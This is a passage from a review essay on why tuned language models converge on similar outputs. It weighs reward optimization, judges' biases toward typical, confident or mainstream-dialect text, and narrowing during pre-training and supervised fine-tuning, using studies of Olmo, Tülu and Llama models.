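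Large language models can use far more context than one previous symbol, so the example exaggerates the limitation. But Dymetman also tested a version of the model that could represent the filtered model exactly, and ordinary gradient training still collapsed when β was small. That collapse must have come from the path of training, as in the account by Sinha and colleagues. These results qualify the claim that the objective causes collapse whatever the algorithm, because with pass-or-fail rewards the objective allows plenty of variety, and the loss comes from the model's limitations or its training.

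### Which answers win

As with best-of-n selection, the formula does not determine whether the winning answers are familiar or strange. Suppose the reference model writes a river metaphor 80% of the time and a pickpocket metaphor 20% of the time, and the judge scores the river at 0.9 and the pickpocket at 1.0. With β at 0.1, the river metaphor still appears in 60% of answers. With β at 0.01, nearly every answer uses the pickpocket metaphor. As the penalty weakens, the output shifts from what was already common to what the judge scores highest.

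The formula also applies to whole answers, and it works the same way for style and content. Suppose half of a model's answers are lists and half are prose, and within each group half use the river metaphor and half the pickpocket. The judge scores lists 0.1 higher than prose but scores the two metaphors equally. With β at 0.01, nearly every answer becomes a list, but the two metaphors remain equally common. If the judge instead scored one metaphor 0.1 higher and scored lists and prose equally, nearly every answer would use that metaphor, and half would still be lists.

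Each prompt has its own optimum, so the argument applies directly only to variety among answers to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts become more alike if the judge consistently rewards the same feature, perhaps lists. Different models become more alike if their judges or reference models have similar preferences. In each case, optimization can make decisive a slight preference that was already present in the judge or reference model.

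## The view that the judges' taste does the narrowing

The second explanation for why tuned models sound alike is that the judges learn a narrow taste from their raters, and optimization then magnifies it. On this view, a judge with broader taste would make the output more varied.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) work this idea out mathematically in *Verbalized Sampling*. Their case for typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text, draws on older findings in psychology. People tend to like things more when they have encountered them before (the mere-exposure effect), to judge easily read text to be truer and better, and to accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

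### How a taste for the typical sharpens output

Zhang and colleagues split the reward for an answer y into its real quality and a bonus for being typical, plus some noise that drops out later:

r(y) = quality(y) + α ln q(y)

Here q(y) is the base model's probability of the answer, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. They also use the base model as the reference model in the KL penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the penalized optimum gives:

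p(y) = q(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β) / Z

Among answers of equal quality, the tuned model's probabilities are therefore proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is above zero, common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely, much as they do at a lower sampling temperature. Without the bias (α = 0), equally good answers would keep their original proportions.

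Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The first answer was twice as likely as the second, so it becomes 2 to the power 6.7, or about 104, times as likely, and its share rises to 99%. The second keeps about 1% and the third almost nothing. If raters preferred surprising text, α would be negative, and at α = −β the three answers would be equally common.

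### The evidence for typicality bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, testing whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also tended to be rated more helpful. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 (each ±0.07).

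However, one of two correct answers may be clearer or more complete than the other, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear, well-formed text. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

*Artificial Hivemind* provides a second source of evidence. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. Answers that were more predictable to a language model tended to get higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.36). The same ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with reward models' scores and 0.31 with the scores of language models used as graders. So predictability tracked people's ratings at least as well as the judges did. But this comparison doesn't hold quality constant either, and most of the language models used to measure predictability had themselves been post-trained.

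### Long answers weaken the effect

The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but the HelpSteer test used the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Log-probabilities add up over a text, so the total for a 200-token answer is 200 times the average. A coefficient of 0.57 on the average is therefore only about 0.003 on the total. The table applies this conversion to the same three answers, with β at 0.1 and all answers equally long.

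| Tokens per answer | Exponent | Shares after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.70 | 99.0%, 1.0%, 0.0% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 71.6%, 24.1%, 4.3% |
| 200 | 1.03 | 60.7%, 29.7%, 9.6% |

The near-total collapse in the worked example thus applies to one-word answers. For a long paragraph, a bias of the measured size would hardly change the proportions unless the penalty were very weak. With β at 0.001, the most common 200-token answer would rise from 60% to 93%. Since the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, these figures illustrate the effect of length and don't estimate the narrowing in any real system. The HelpSteer result supports the claim that raters favor predictable text, but it doesn't show that this preference is strong enough to collapse a model's stories or essays.

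### Length, confidence and house style

Typicality is only one possible taste. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for others in five reward models, including an older one called DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they gave each model a wrong answer to a grade-school math problem and two correct ones, one concise (171 words on average) and one wordy (477 words). A model without this bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length.

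DeBERTa picked the correct answer far more often when it was wordy, while several newer models picked it less often when it was wordy. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. On a broader set of prompts, however, one newer model's scores still rose with length (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa), possibly because the longer answers were better.

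All five reward models did penalize hedging. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They also tended to score wrong answers higher when stated flatly than when hedged. Tuning against any of the five would therefore push a chatbot toward a confident tone, while the effect on length would depend on the judge.

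Fein and colleagues also tested whether rewards depend on how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing. They measured how much more predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one model than to a group of others, then compared that with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it was between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. These correlations don't separate style from quality, so a reward model may favor text that resembles Qwen's because Qwen's answers are often good. If the preference is about style, developers who use the same public preference data could all be training their models to write in the same few styles.

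Punctuation and formatting vary more between companies than a universal taste would suggest. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 tuned models for essays on everyday topics and counted em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5, so in that case tuning seems to have removed them.

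Freeburg argues that raters like orderly prose and that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever looks orderly. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compares finished models that had also been through supervised fine-tuning, and it includes no reward models.

### Scores for African American Language

Raters and reward models may also favor one variety of English over another. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language and on what the paper calls White Mainstream English. The researchers took a standard set of prompts with better and worse answers and converted the texts into African American Language, using rules that changed both grammar and spelling. One prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the converted texts, and the drop was statistically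 significant for 12 of the 17 models.

All 17 reward models scored the mainstream versions of the answers higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. The mainstream versions scored higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. A chatbot tuned against such a judge would learn to answer everyone in the mainstream variety, making its answers to different speakers more alike.

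The results were mixed when people had written both versions. On these texts, which came mostly from social media, six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The rule-based conversions may have scored low partly because they read unnaturally. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they were not answers to anything and the reward models had to score them with an empty prompt. *Rejected Dialects* therefore gives good evidence that reward models score the converted text lower, but weaker evidence that they do so for the dialect as people actually write it.

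### Many raters, one score

A judge can also have a narrower taste than any of its raters, because training combines their choices into a single score. Suppose 70% of raters choose a river metaphor over a pickpocket metaphor 95% of the time, while the other 30% choose the pickpocket 95% of the time. The river wins 68% of all comparisons, so a reward model scores it 0.75 higher. The gap would be the same if every rater chose the river 68% of the time. If the two metaphors start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the tuned model uses the river metaphor more than 99.9% of the time, even though 30% of raters strongly prefer the pickpocket.

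Combining raters' choices can favor a bland answer even if it is nobody's favorite and no rater has a taste for blandness. For example, a third of raters might like comic metaphors best, a third grim ones and a third scientific ones, while all of them rank the river second. The river then wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the other metaphors, because it loses only among the raters who like that metaphor best. With equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1, the river rises from 25% to 99.7% of the output.

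Jiang and colleagues argue that real judges have this problem because developers train them as if there were a single "consensus notion of quality". In their data, people often disagreed about which of two answers to an open-ended prompt was better. A reward model could also give quite different scores to answers that people rated about the same on average, so tuning would treat one as clearly better.

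They also found that judges' scores tracked average human ratings less closely where the raters disagreed most. For the 30 answers with the most varied ratings, the correlation between reward model scores and average ratings was close to zero, compared with 0.33 for all 750 answers. Part of this drop is probably statistical, because answers with ratings spread across the whole scale all have averages near the middle, which leaves little difference for a judge to predict. Thirty answers is also a small sample.

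The result also depends on how disagreement is measured. When Jiang and colleagues defined it as the share of raters outside the largest group, the correlation for the 30 most disputed answers was 0.38, slightly higher than for the full set. They describe their findings as consistent across measures, but the reward-model result under this measure is an exception. The human ratings show that people's tastes differ, as the argument about averaging assumes, but they give less support to the claim that judges do especially badly on disputed answers.

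### When the prompt asks for a different style

A single score would do less harm if reward models adjusted it to what each user asked for. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether they do, using 1,097 sets of four answers. In each set, language models responded to the same task in clearly different styles, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. A language model then wrote a prompt for each answer that called for its style. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

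When a prompt described the style the user wanted, the best of 24 reward models scored the matching answer above a mismatched one 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked the matching answer first of four 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Two models tuned with DPO, which can also serve as judges, did so 30% and 31% of the time. These judges therefore often give their highest score to an answer in a different style from the one requested.

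This failure narrows style only if the errors consistently favor one style. A judge that made random mistakes would add noise, but one that kept choosing the formal, detailed answer would push every user's results toward that style. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these cases. Some of the errors may come from ambiguous prompts, since people checked only a fifth of the sets and Zhou and Li report no human score for comparison.

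### Sameness across models

If developers' judges share a taste, the models trained against those judges should become more similar. Jiang and colleagues found that two different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

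For each prompt, the team also took all 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be 1 if each model's answers were entirely separate and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is therefore closer to separation than to full mixing. They accept that some real similarity remains, because answers to the same prompt passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as answers that expressed different ideas.

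Shared taste among judges is only one possible cause. Jiang and colleagues also suggest shared training data and contamination by text from other models, but they don't determine which is responsible. Writers have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may also be reflecting people's habits.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to find out why language models reuse the same names, settings and jobs in their stories. They asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and a character named Elias in 26.5%. The 11 words also included the names Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker and librarian.

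The lighthouse recurred across the models, but the most common names mostly differed from model to model. Elias came mainly from Gemini, Mara from GPT and Elara from Olmo. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) also finds that each model family has its own recurring characters, such as Aris Thorne for Gemini and Elara Voss for GPT.

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in published novels and in Olmo 3's public training data. The table shows how often each word occurs per million words.

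| | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

These figures fit poorly with typicality bias. If raters' liking for familiar text determined the names, models should use common ones, but Elara is almost absent from the novels. A base model might still assign Elara a high probability after a request for a story, which Hamilton and Mimno did not measure. The per-token estimate of α also suggests that the bias is too weak to explain the choice of names. Choosing a name that is ten times as likely raises a 500-token story's average log-probability by about 0.005, which would add only about 0.003 to its reward.

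The paper's abstract points to preference data as the place where the words occur. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% of those in its DPO data and 10.9% of those in its reinforcement learning data. But the fine-tuning data contains more such stories, 2,092 against 918 for the other two stages combined. Overall, the words appear in only 3,053 of 78,958 post-training stories. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the training data, before or during post-training, cannot explain the habit.

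Hamilton and Mimno speculate instead that tuning teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which appear often in the training stories. Harmless tales about lighthouse keepers would then be among the few kinds left. This would still be narrowing by taste, but a taste for safe stories rather than typical ones.

Hamilton and Mimno didn't make two comparisons that would test the role of preferences more directly. In the DPO pairs, they counted words only in the chosen stories. If the name Elias is just as common in the rejected ones, there is no obvious reason why DPO would make it more common. They also didn't check whether reward models score lighthouse stories higher than other stories of similar quality.

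An experiment with banned names suggests that the particular names matter less than the tendency to settle on a few. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. When they told the models to avoid the usual names, the models began to overuse new ones. A specific preference for "Elara" can't explain why another name takes over when that one is banned, but a sharpened distribution can. In the example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and an exponent of 6.7, removing the first answer would give the second 99.9% of the remaining probability. Any process that concentrates probability this heavily on the leading answers would produce the same pattern, with or without a judge.

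## The view that narrowing begins before any judge is used

By the time developers use a learned judge, a model has been through pre-training and usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If it already gives nearly the same answer every time, neither the mathematics of reward optimization nor the judges' preferences can explain much of the sameness. The narrowing could have happened in pre-training, when the model learned which continuations are likely, or in SFT, when it learned to imitate a particular set of answers.

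Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, make the strongest case that narrowing starts in pre-training. They argue that base models already lean toward a few answers and that SFT brings out this tendency.

### Similarity after supervised fine-tuning

After every stage of post-training, Fortier and colleagues collected fifty answers from four models to each of the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. The table shows how close in meaning the answers were on average, where 1 means identical.

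| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already similar after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the samples that Fortier and colleagues print, the smaller Olmo model compares time to a river at all three training stages. Heavier formatting, such as bold type, appeared later, so ideas and layout may have narrowed at different times.

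The table leaves out the base models because they need a special prompt before they will answer, so it doesn't show how much SFT contributed. The small differences also understate the effect of the later stages. If distance is 1 minus similarity, those stages removed 13% to 20% of the distance left after SFT in the Olmo models and about a third in the Tülu models. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that two answers can pass the 0.8 mark without sharing an idea.

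The requests that produced the most similar answers after SFT were mostly the same ones that did so at the end of training (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next). Fortier and colleagues conclude that the later stages don't change which requests produce similar answers. But the ranking might persist whatever caused the narrowing, because some requests allow less variety than others. For example, a writer has fewer options for a sentence ending in "apple" than for a story.

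### Planting metaphors in the tuning data

To find out whether SFT creates preferences or only exposes them, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 instructions and answers that contained no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors to teach the format, avoiding the topics and images they planned to test. They then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics.

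For most topics, the model clearly used one comparison more than any other. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow, language to a map and hope to a compass. On average, a topic's most common comparison made up 39% of the answers. The tuning data contained none of these comparisons, so the model probably learned them in pre-training.

Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the tuning data and trained the base model again. The result depended on how often the model already used the added image. A single copy of the most common image raised its share to between 48% and 92%, while the sixth most common reached only 1% to 12%. They also added food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon," and the model used none of them.

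Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. This is too strong, because in another of their tests the model began to use the sandwich metaphor after they planted five to seven copies of it in the tuning set. Seven copies are less than 1% of that set. Developers' tuning sets can contain millions of examples, and a habit of the models that wrote the answers could recur in them thousands of times.

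The food metaphors also made the model's favorite metaphors less common. In a version of the experiment that adjusted all the model's weights, the photograph fell from 79% to 32% of the nostalgia metaphors and the river from 57% to 39% of the time metaphors, although the model never mentioned a cupcake or a sandwich. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs. If it isn't, a few unusual examples can broaden a model's output even when the model doesn't copy them. That would count against Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that more varied SFT data might not help.

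The experiment covers five topics and one base model, and its tuning set was about two thousand times smaller than Olmo 3's. It was also not free of judges' influence. A reward model selected which version of the tuned model to test, but only from the last few rounds of training, so its effect was probably slight. Claude, a tuned chatbot, wrote the added metaphors, which may have mattered more because they could have steered the model toward the kind of image Claude would use.

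### What base models already prefer

Fortier and colleagues also looked for these preferences directly in base models. They gave three base models the unfinished text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the completions varied widely. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." before the text, the completions became much more alike. The table shows the most common image for each topic with that opening.

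| | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

A base model can therefore be very repetitive without any post-training. But its most common answers aren't always those of the tuned model. Olmo's base model most often used the thief, while the printed samples from its tuned versions all use the river. In Llama, the most common answer changed after SFT for three of the five topics.

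The concentration also depended on the prompt. When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, 99% of the completions about time used a river or a thief. When it gave three coherent but less conventional ones, 71% used other images, 26 in all. So a base model can write conventionally or unconventionally, and on this account SFT keeps it writing conventionally.

Some preferences that seem to come from pre-training could be habits of tuned chatbots that the base model picked up. "Sure! Happy to help." is typical of chatbots, and chatbot prose has spread across the web since late 2022, so recent base models have probably trained on a good deal of it. This explanation is less likely for the result with well-known metaphors, because nothing in that prompt was typical of a chatbot.

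In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found a similar pattern with a simpler test. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and gave the same prompts to three open models at each stage of their training. The table shows how often each version gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
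| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced variety the most each time. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the variety of answers in a category fell from the equivalent of about nine equally common answers to 2.5 after SFT and 2.1 by the end of training. Part of the drop during SFT comes from the model learning to answer at all.

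Parikh avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities that each base model assigned to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, against 17% by chance. In the largest model, SFT left that figure at 68% but raised the common answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. People also favor common answers, but less strongly. Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, but 31% of the first answers American students gave in an older survey.

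One common answer, "serendipity," doesn't fit this account. When Parikh asked for any word at all, the 105 models gave it 46% of the time. The largest Olmo base model never gave it in 199 tries, but the SFT version did 14% of the time, and later training stages reduced this to 2%. SFT thus seems to have introduced the answer, and later training made it less common. The story names that Hamilton and Mimno studied are a similar case, because Elias and Elara are too rare in Olmo 3's pre-training data to explain how often the models use them.

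### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues included the base model in their comparison, so they could measure the loss of variety from the start. They collected sixteen answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Besides the Think and Instruct versions, they tested six RL-Zero models, which are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows the change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

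| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came at SFT, when it learned to imitate answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct figure is harder to interpret because its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. Variety had already fallen by 62% at that point, and the second round of SFT restored some of it, reducing the loss to 38%. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources, including several GPT models, probably explains the recovery, although any retraining of such a narrow model might have increased its variety.

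DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Think having little left to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed 37% of the variety Instruct still had but only 11% of what Think still had. A judge had also graded some of the Instruct pairs but none of the Think pairs, so the larger loss in Instruct is consistent with the judge-based explanations, though this is a single comparison.

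The figure for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does not narrow output, because these models hardly improved on the base model. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model used as a grader rated their stories above the base model's only about half the time.

The reward also somewhat affected how much variety remained. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while the one trained on code kept 88%. In Instruct, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on the mathematics problems, even though the reward came from checking the answer.

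The answers lost variety in meaning rather than wording. Across the tasks, the effective number of different answers among the sixteen, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On story prompts, Think's semantic variety dropped from 0.54 to 0.20 while its lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models' answers express the same ideas in varied words. Base models often repeat phrases within an answer, which lowers the lexical measure, so some of the lexical gain may come from less repetition within answers rather than greater differences between them.

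Think's SFT stage reduced variety most on a set of questions that includes contested topics (a 78% loss) and on questions about common misconceptions (79%). Karouzos and colleagues tested whether this happened because Think reasons at length before it answers. They gave the models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer directly. Accuracy fell by as much as 32% on the harder tasks, but variety didn't return on nearly all tasks. The narrowing is therefore in what the models have learned rather than in the format of their answers.

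### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A model's answers become less varied as it stops making mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong. To estimate how much of the lost variety came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured the average distance in meaning among all sixteen answers, then among only the correct ones. If the distance fell by 0.10 among all the answers and by 0.06 among the correct ones, 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers, and the rest would come from removing errors.

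| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The variety lost was therefore mostly wrong answers on the programming tasks and mostly correct ones on the others. The programming figures may be too low, because text embeddings are poor at measuring how programs differ. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs, Think's HumanEval solutions had an average difference of 0.53. They contrast this with 0.89 for the base model, but that figure comes from a different benchmark, MBPP, so the gap may partly reflect the change of benchmark rather than narrowing.

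Correct answers to the grade-school mathematics problems had little variety left. The base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and these amounted to 1.7 effectively different answers. Think and Instruct generally got more right, but their correct answers amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6. Having more correct answers can raise the Vendi score, so the comparison probably understates the narrowing.

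Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy on these problems by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Much of that difference is because Think was already right 93% of the time, but voting also helps less when the answers are nearly identical.

The method needs a program that can pick out the correct answers, so it can't be applied to stories or contested opinions, where a loss of variety matters most.

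### What happens to fiction

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked more closely at what stories lose during post-training. They took 3,353 stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop with set prompts, and StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points and had it continued by the base version of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and by the version from each stage of post-training. They then compared these continuations with what the human author had written.

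For every ending, they measured how far the meaning moved from each sentence to the next and how uneven these jumps were (their standard deviation divided by their average). A story that stays on one subject and then abruptly switches to another scores high on unevenness. They also classified the emotion in each sentence and used style embeddings to measure how much the style varied between stories. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*.

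| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Style variance (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The emotional tone of the endings changed too. About 20% of sentences in the human endings expressed conflict, compared with 47% in the base model's and 7.5% in the final model's. Neutral sentences made up 29% of the human endings, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's.

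Li and colleagues consider whether post-training just tones down overwrought writing, as an editor would. They reject the idea, partly because they say the final model was farther from human emotion than the base model. Their figures don't support this. The final model was closer than the base model to the human authors on conflict, and about as far from them on neutral sentences, but in the opposite direction. The style results support their case better, because each stage up to DPO moved the model farther from the magazine's authors.

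SFT narrowed this model's style most across endings to different stories, but preference tuning (DPO) narrowed it most among endings to the same story. Across different stories, style variance fell by 86% at SFT. Some of that drop reflects how erratic the base model was, with six times the human variance, and some may reflect the prompt, since the base model saw only the opening while the tuned versions were also told to continue it. When Li and colleagues compared five endings to the same opening, variance fell by only 17% at SFT and then by about half at DPO.

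The three kinds of story also converged. The share of sentences expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict differed between the sources by 17.8 percentage points in the human endings and by 3.3 in the final model's. The range of unevenness shrank by 62%, and the largest distance in style between two sources fell from 0.61 to 0.01. *The New Yorker* stories changed most because they had been the most distinctive. These figures compare the human authors with the finished model, so they don't show which stage brought the sources together.

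Li and colleagues then compared the base and tuned versions of three models from other companies. Tuning reduced the share of emotional sentences for every model and source, but it narrowed style less consistently.

### Studies that place the loss later or find none

Older work attributed more of the narrowing to preference tuning. In 2024 Kirk and colleagues found that models' outputs varied less after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and this became a standard reference for the claim that RLHF homogenizes output. But because the comparison starts from the SFT model, it doesn't measure the variety already lost during SFT, which could have been large.

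Later studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories, while O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) found it at the reward stage on creative tasks. Dang and colleagues (2025) traced the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT. The disagreement may partly reflect the different tasks. Li and colleagues, who also studied fiction, found that the main loss of diversity among responses to the same prompt came at DPO.

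Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, found no significant difference between four base models and their tuned versions (all p-values were above 0.25). Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", divided each feature's rate in a model's writing by its rate in a collection of human writing, and compared the average ratios within each pair.

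That is weak evidence that tuning has no effect. The average ratio fell by 14% in one pair and rose by 138%, 174% and 1,194% in the others. A few extreme features dominate these averages. One tuned model, for example, used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human writers did. A test on 24 features can therefore easily miss a real increase. The ratios also don't measure how much a model's answers differ from one another. A model could use every feature at the human rate and still give the same answer each time.

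One of the counts does suggest that narrowing begins early. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no preference tuning, used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human collection. However, that collection was the Pile, which dates from 2020, and Llama trained on newer text that may include chatbot output.

### Why the stages do not identify the cause

Fortier and colleagues write that convergence is in place "before any reward signal is introduced". This is true of Olmo 3's own training, but not of the text it learned from. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) answers came largely from other companies' tuned models, so if optimizing against a judge had narrowed those models' output, the narrowing would appear in Olmo 3 at SFT.

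A small change at the later stages is equally weak evidence about the effect of a learned judge, because those stages often don't use one. Much of the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 uses verifiable rewards, and no judge graded the DPO pairs for Olmo 3 Think. In these models, a judge could have the most influence at SFT, even though nothing scores the model's answers there, and the least during reinforcement learning.

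Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) come closest to separating these influences in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of summaries, continued with preference tuning, and measured how much sixteen summaries of the same news article varied in meaning. The last column of the table is for PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model.

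| Summaries used for SFT | After SFT | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, by people | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| News articles, by people | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Both of these | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| News articles, by Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The variety of the model's summaries depended heavily on the source of the SFT answers. After training on summaries by the larger Llama, which had itself been preference-tuned, the model had less than a quarter of the variety it had after training on human-written news summaries. It also picked up the larger Llama's phrasing. A template that begins "The article discusses" appeared in about 10% of its summaries and 10.5% of the larger Llama's, but in only about 0.2% of the human ones. Yet a grader preferred this model's news summaries to the human ones 83% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained on human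 summaries.

This is strong evidence that a tuned teacher can pass on a narrow style, but it doesn't show that a judge made the teacher's style narrow. Many people wrote the human summaries, whereas the other set came from one model with one prompt. Any single source might have had a similar effect, even one never tuned against a judge.

The same experiment shows that preference tuning can narrow output by itself. After SFT on human-written Reddit summaries, PPO with a reward model trained on human choices cut variety by more than half. Some of the lost variety may have been poor summaries, since the model had never trained on news. After SFT on human-written news summaries, preference tuning left variety unchanged, but DPO also barely improved quality, raising the model's win rate against human summaries from 55% to 57%.

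In the last row of the table, PPO raised variety from 0.07 to 0.22, even though its reward model had learned to score the teacher's summaries higher. The study suggests that the model explored more because it trained on its own output, and that the KL penalty kept it from adopting the teacher's templates. The second explanation is puzzling, because a penalty for moving away from a narrow model should keep the output narrow. Unstable training, which the study reports for PPO elsewhere, may better explain the increase.

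### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate a judge's influence from earlier narrowing, researchers would need to control who wrote the SFT answers. They could start with a base model trained only on text from before chatbots and fine-tune three copies on the same prompts. One copy would imitate answers by many people. Another would imitate a teacher model that had learned only from human answers. The third would imitate the same teacher after developers had tuned it against a learned judge. The three sets of answers should be similar in length and quality.

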